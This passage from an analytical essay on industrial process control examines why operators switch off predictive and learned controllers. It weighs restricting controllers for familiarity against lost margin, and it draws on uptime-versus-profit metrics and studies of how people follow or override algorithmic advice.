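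Unfamiliar moves also lower uptime. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator may turn MPC off whenever its actions make no sense to them, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. Their example is a paper machine with two steam pressures and two moisture targets. Previously, a separate loop used each pressure to control one moisture reading. When a disturbance pushed both readings off target, one loop brought its reading back, while the other ran out of steam pressure and left its reading too high. MPC instead lets the first reading drop below its target, because the extra drying there brings the second reading closer to its own. An operator used to separate loops could easily conclude that the controller had overreacted.

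Operators have a reason to leave a controller on if it relieves them of a chore, because they have to do the chore themselves when it is off. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that the Japanese company ENEOS Materials deliberately chose a task of this kind for its learned controller. In 2022, operators of one purification tower at its Yokkaichi plant were still repeatedly adjusting valves by hand to keep the tower's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

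### How much of the lost time familiarity could recover

None of these accounts divides the lost hours by cause, so any estimate has to start from a guess. Let f be the share of off hours that a more recognizable controller would recover. Its uptime is then U0 + f(1 − U0), and the break-even rule gives the largest margin loss worth accepting:

| Share of off hours recovered | Starting from 77% uptime | Starting from 86% uptime |
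|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 23.0% | 14.0% |

A quarter seems a fairly generous guess for an ordinary plant, given the many other causes, but it is not absurdly high. If an operator switches the controller off at a random moment in a 12-hour shift and leaves it off until the shift ends, the plant loses six hours of controller use on average. At 77% uptime, one or two such episodes a week would account for a quarter of the off hours.

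On that guess, familiarity alone justifies a margin loss of about 4–7%. Slowing the temperature controller by a tenth stays well within that limit. The three-leaf tree, at 8%, slightly exceeds it, and halving the controller's speed far exceeds it.

However, smoothing may also recover operating hours because a gentle controller tolerates larger model errors. It can stay on after its model has gone out of date, whether or not operators find it familiar. Simplicity may help engineers in a similar way. Perry (2019) notes in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* that controllers have become more complex while many plants have fewer experienced engineers to look after them. Forbes and colleagues add that many practitioners choose simple, somewhat less accurate process models because a non-expert can check whether the numbers are plausible.

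Some remedies recover uptime without giving up any margin. Forbes and colleagues suggest showing operators where the controller expects to take the process, marking the limits that hold a variable off target, and discussing examples of odd but correct moves. If a better screen recovers as many hours of uptime as restricting the controller would, the restriction gives up margin unnecessarily.

A screen of this kind is easier to build for MPC, which already calculates its future moves and active limits. A neural policy produces only the next action, so a designer would have to run it in a simulator to forecast its later actions, and the forecast would be only as accurate as the simulator. This makes a restriction somewhat more attractive for learned controllers than for MPC.

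Maintenance is another alternative. Modén and Lundh show that the best time to update a slowly declining model is when the current rate of loss equals the average yearly cost of the decline and the updates together. Suppose a controller initially gains €1 million a year, and without updates this falls linearly to half over three years. If an update costs €100,000 and restores the full gain, the best interval is about 13 months, and decline and updates together cost about €183,000 a year. Leaving the model alone for three years costs an average of €250,000 a year. Regular updates would save about 7% of the initial gain, roughly as much as the whole allowance for familiarity.

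### Why uptime misleads

A controller can be on and do almost nothing. Boder once investigated a catalytic cracker's optimizer that refinery operators had left off for quite a while. Over time they had clamped most of the limits in the controllers beneath it, so the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder has seen clamped limits more often than any other problem with these controllers. An owner who looked only at the uptime of the lower controllers might have missed the problem.

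In *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), Patwardhan and McIntyre, also of Matrikon, recommend tracking "effective utilization", which measures how much freedom a controller has left to move its inputs. If operators had pinned 10 of 15 inputs, a simple version of this measure would be 33% even if the controller were always on. A healthy controller can also have a low figure, because it holds some inputs at their limits when that is profitable. A low figure is worrying when operators have set the limits tighter than the plant requires.

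The break-even rule is harder to apply when operators narrow a controller's limits. An operator who distrusts a controller may do this instead of switching it off, and U0 does not include the resulting loss in performance. Uptime alone then understates the benefit of a recognizable controller. A plant that judges its operators by uptime may also end up with controllers that are always on but whose limits are too tight for them to adjust anything.

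Modén and Lundh measure profit directly instead. Their formula takes the value of production and subtracts the cost of energy and materials, and the cost of each limit violation multiplied by how often it happens. In an invented example, uptime stays at 100% but the controller's model goes out of date. The standard deviation of the critical variable rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the back-off from 0.49 to 0.90, and violations from 0.8% to 2.6% of the time. Production falls by 9% and profit by 11%.

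Some hours are also worth more than others. Suppose a controller gains €1,000 an hour 90% of the time and €6,000 an hour in the remaining 10%, when the feed or the weather changes quickly. If operators switch it off in those difficult hours, its uptime is 90% but it earns only 60% of what it could. If operators left a restricted version on throughout, the restriction could reduce the margin by up to 40% without lowering total earnings. A calculation based on uptime alone would put that limit at 10%.

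That example assumes the controller performs well in difficult hours. Sometimes the model is wrong in those conditions and the operators are right to take over, so higher uptime would lose money. A smoothed controller may also lose most of its margin when the plant needs fast corrections. The rule holds in such cases only if U0 and U1 are shares of the potential gain instead of time, and L is calculated from the hours in which the restricted controller would run.

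Comparing uptime and profit across plants would not answer the question either, because a plant with good instruments and well-trained operators will probably have high uptime and high profit whichever controller it uses. Finding out whether a change in the algorithm changes people's behavior requires an experiment.

### Experiments with people who could ignore an algorithm

The closest match to a recognizable controller comes from Alibaba's warehouses in China, where software tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages and that these departures increased packing time overall.

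Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes a worker has information the algorithm lacks, for example that a coat will fold into a smaller box. At other times, the worker takes a larger box because the instructions are complicated to carry out. The researchers built a model to predict which orders workers were likely to repack, and a new algorithm that adjusted the recommended box for those orders.

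Sun and colleagues then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. They report that among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. An abstract on the Kellogg School of Management's page for the paper gives slightly different switching rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, but a similar reduction.

Because each order was randomly assigned to an algorithm, the change in the instructions very probably caused the change in behavior. The new algorithm also saved time, even though it recommended boxes that the original would not have chosen. But it removed only about a fifth of the switching, although its designers had data on thousands of similar decisions and were specifically trying to reduce switching. If a recognizable controller recovered the same fraction of off hours, it would break even at a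 margin loss of 5.5% from a starting uptime of 77%, or 3% from 86%. Packing is very different from running a refinery, but the result gives some reason to doubt that operators would never override a restricted policy.

The warehouse result also suggests a narrower restriction. Sun and colleagues simplified only the instructions that workers were likely to reject. A plant could similarly use its override log to identify the situations where operators usually intervene, and restrict a learned controller only in those. If those situations supply a fifth of the margin and the restriction loses a third of the value in them, the total margin loss is about 7%, compared with 33% if the controller is restricted everywhere. The saving would be smaller if the moves that operators dislike were also the most profitable.

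Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, review other work on people who can ignore an algorithm. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented "algorithm aversion", a general preference for relying on people instead of algorithms. In a 2018 paper, they suggested that people want some control over the outcome, and they reduced the aversion by letting people adjust the algorithm's output. According to the paper's title, even slight adjustments are enough.

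If operators respond similarly, a plant could leave the controller unchanged and give its operators a little control over it. In the temperature example, letting operators move the target up to 0.1 units further from the limit would lose at most 4% of the margin. Raising uptime from 77% to just over 80% would recover that loss. The range has to be narrow, because a 2-unit shift of the limit in the same example lost 85% of the margin.

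Another approach in the review is to recommend small changes to what people already do. Bastani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the most useful short "tips", assuming that people follow advice more readily when it is close to their current practice, and validated the approach in a controlled experiment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that researchers studying simple or interpretable advice often assume people will follow it perfectly. The 23% illustration earlier in this section is based on the same assumption.

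Overriding an algorithm is sometimes right. In a field experiment at a retailer of automotive replacement parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were growing and reduced it for products in decline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take this to mean that merchants have better information than the tool when there is little sales history. A control-room operator who has just heard a pump making an odd noise is in a similar position, and leaving the controller on because it is familiar might do harm.

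Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied price changes for 32,000 retail products in 12 countries by blocking some of the changes that staff proposed. A plant could not safely block its operators' overrides, but it could leave operators free to intervene during the kind of alternating trial suggested earlier for imitation weights, and record what they do.

Differences between packing boxes and working in a control room limit how far these results carry over. A packer makes a separate decision about each box, and a bad one wastes a little cardboard or a minute of work. An operator's intervention may last a whole shift, affects every later hour, and may prevent an accident. The controller also acts unless somebody stops it, whereas a packer has to carry out each recommendation. Operators may therefore tolerate moves they would never have made themselves, until one alarms them.

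### Advice that people follow only some of the time

The break-even rule treats each hour separately, but a controller that operators keep interrupting may do worse than one would expect from its on and off hours alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how this can happen, using a model in which a person follows the algorithm's recommendation with probability θ at each decision and otherwise does what they have always done.

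One of their examples has five states. Old practice goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, which then earns 1 at every step. The algorithm recommends going through state 2 instead, which earns an extra 0.1 on the way to state 4. But people have never had to deal with state 2, and their usual response there leads to state 5, which loses 1 at every step forever. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the expected total is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95):

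| Share of recommendations followed | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0% (old practice) | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 77% | 0.361 |
| 86% | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.550 |

The recommended policy is the best one if people always follow it, but if they follow it 86% of the time, the result is worse than if they had ignored it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which this loss is arbitrarily large.

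Their larger simulations give less dramatic results. In one, a machine wears out gradually, and its owner has to decide when to repair it. If the owner always follows the advice, the best policy is to start repairs in the fifth of eight conditions, the eighth being a breakdown. If the owner's habit is never to repair, recommending that policy loses up to 13.3% of the return that better-adapted advice would earn, but it loses nothing once the owner follows at least 88% of the advice. If the owner's habit is more sensible and includes repairs after a breakdown, the largest loss is 4%. These are percentages of total return, so the losses could be considerably larger as shares of the improvement over the owner's habit.

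Finding the best advice for a given θ is no harder than the original problem. The designer assumes that the person takes the recommended action with probability θ and the habitual one otherwise, then optimizes as usual. If θ is uncertain, planning for its lowest plausible value gives the best guarantee. A designer could train a learned controller similarly, by having a simulated operator take over at random moments so that the policy learns to avoid situations where a takeover would go badly.

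The conclusion changes if people follow the algorithm either all the time or not at all. The average result is then θ times the algorithm's value plus (1 − θ) times that of old practice, and the unrestricted policy is the best recommendation whatever θ is. The break-even rule rests on this assumption, so under it a restriction can improve the average result only by raising uptime. In the five-state example, however, a policy that avoids state 2 does better at 86% compliance without raising compliance.

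Control rooms fall between these cases. Operators who switch a controller off usually leave it off for hours, so they do not alternate with it at every decision, but they do take over the plant in whatever state the controller left it. If the plant is at five limits at once, where nobody has run it by hand, their usual response may be wrong.

The break-even calculation can also include the cost of these handovers. In the temperature example, the full-speed controller gains €2,355 a day over manual operation. If operators switch it off once a week and each handover costs €1,000 in off-specification product, then at 77% uptime a restricted controller that made handovers harmless could lose almost 8% of that margin and still break even without running any extra hours.

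An imitation constraint is the restriction most likely to help here, because it tends to keep the plant in conditions operators have handled before. A smooth policy can move the plant just as far into unfamiliar conditions, only more slowly. A short decision tree can too, even though everyone in the control room understands its rules.
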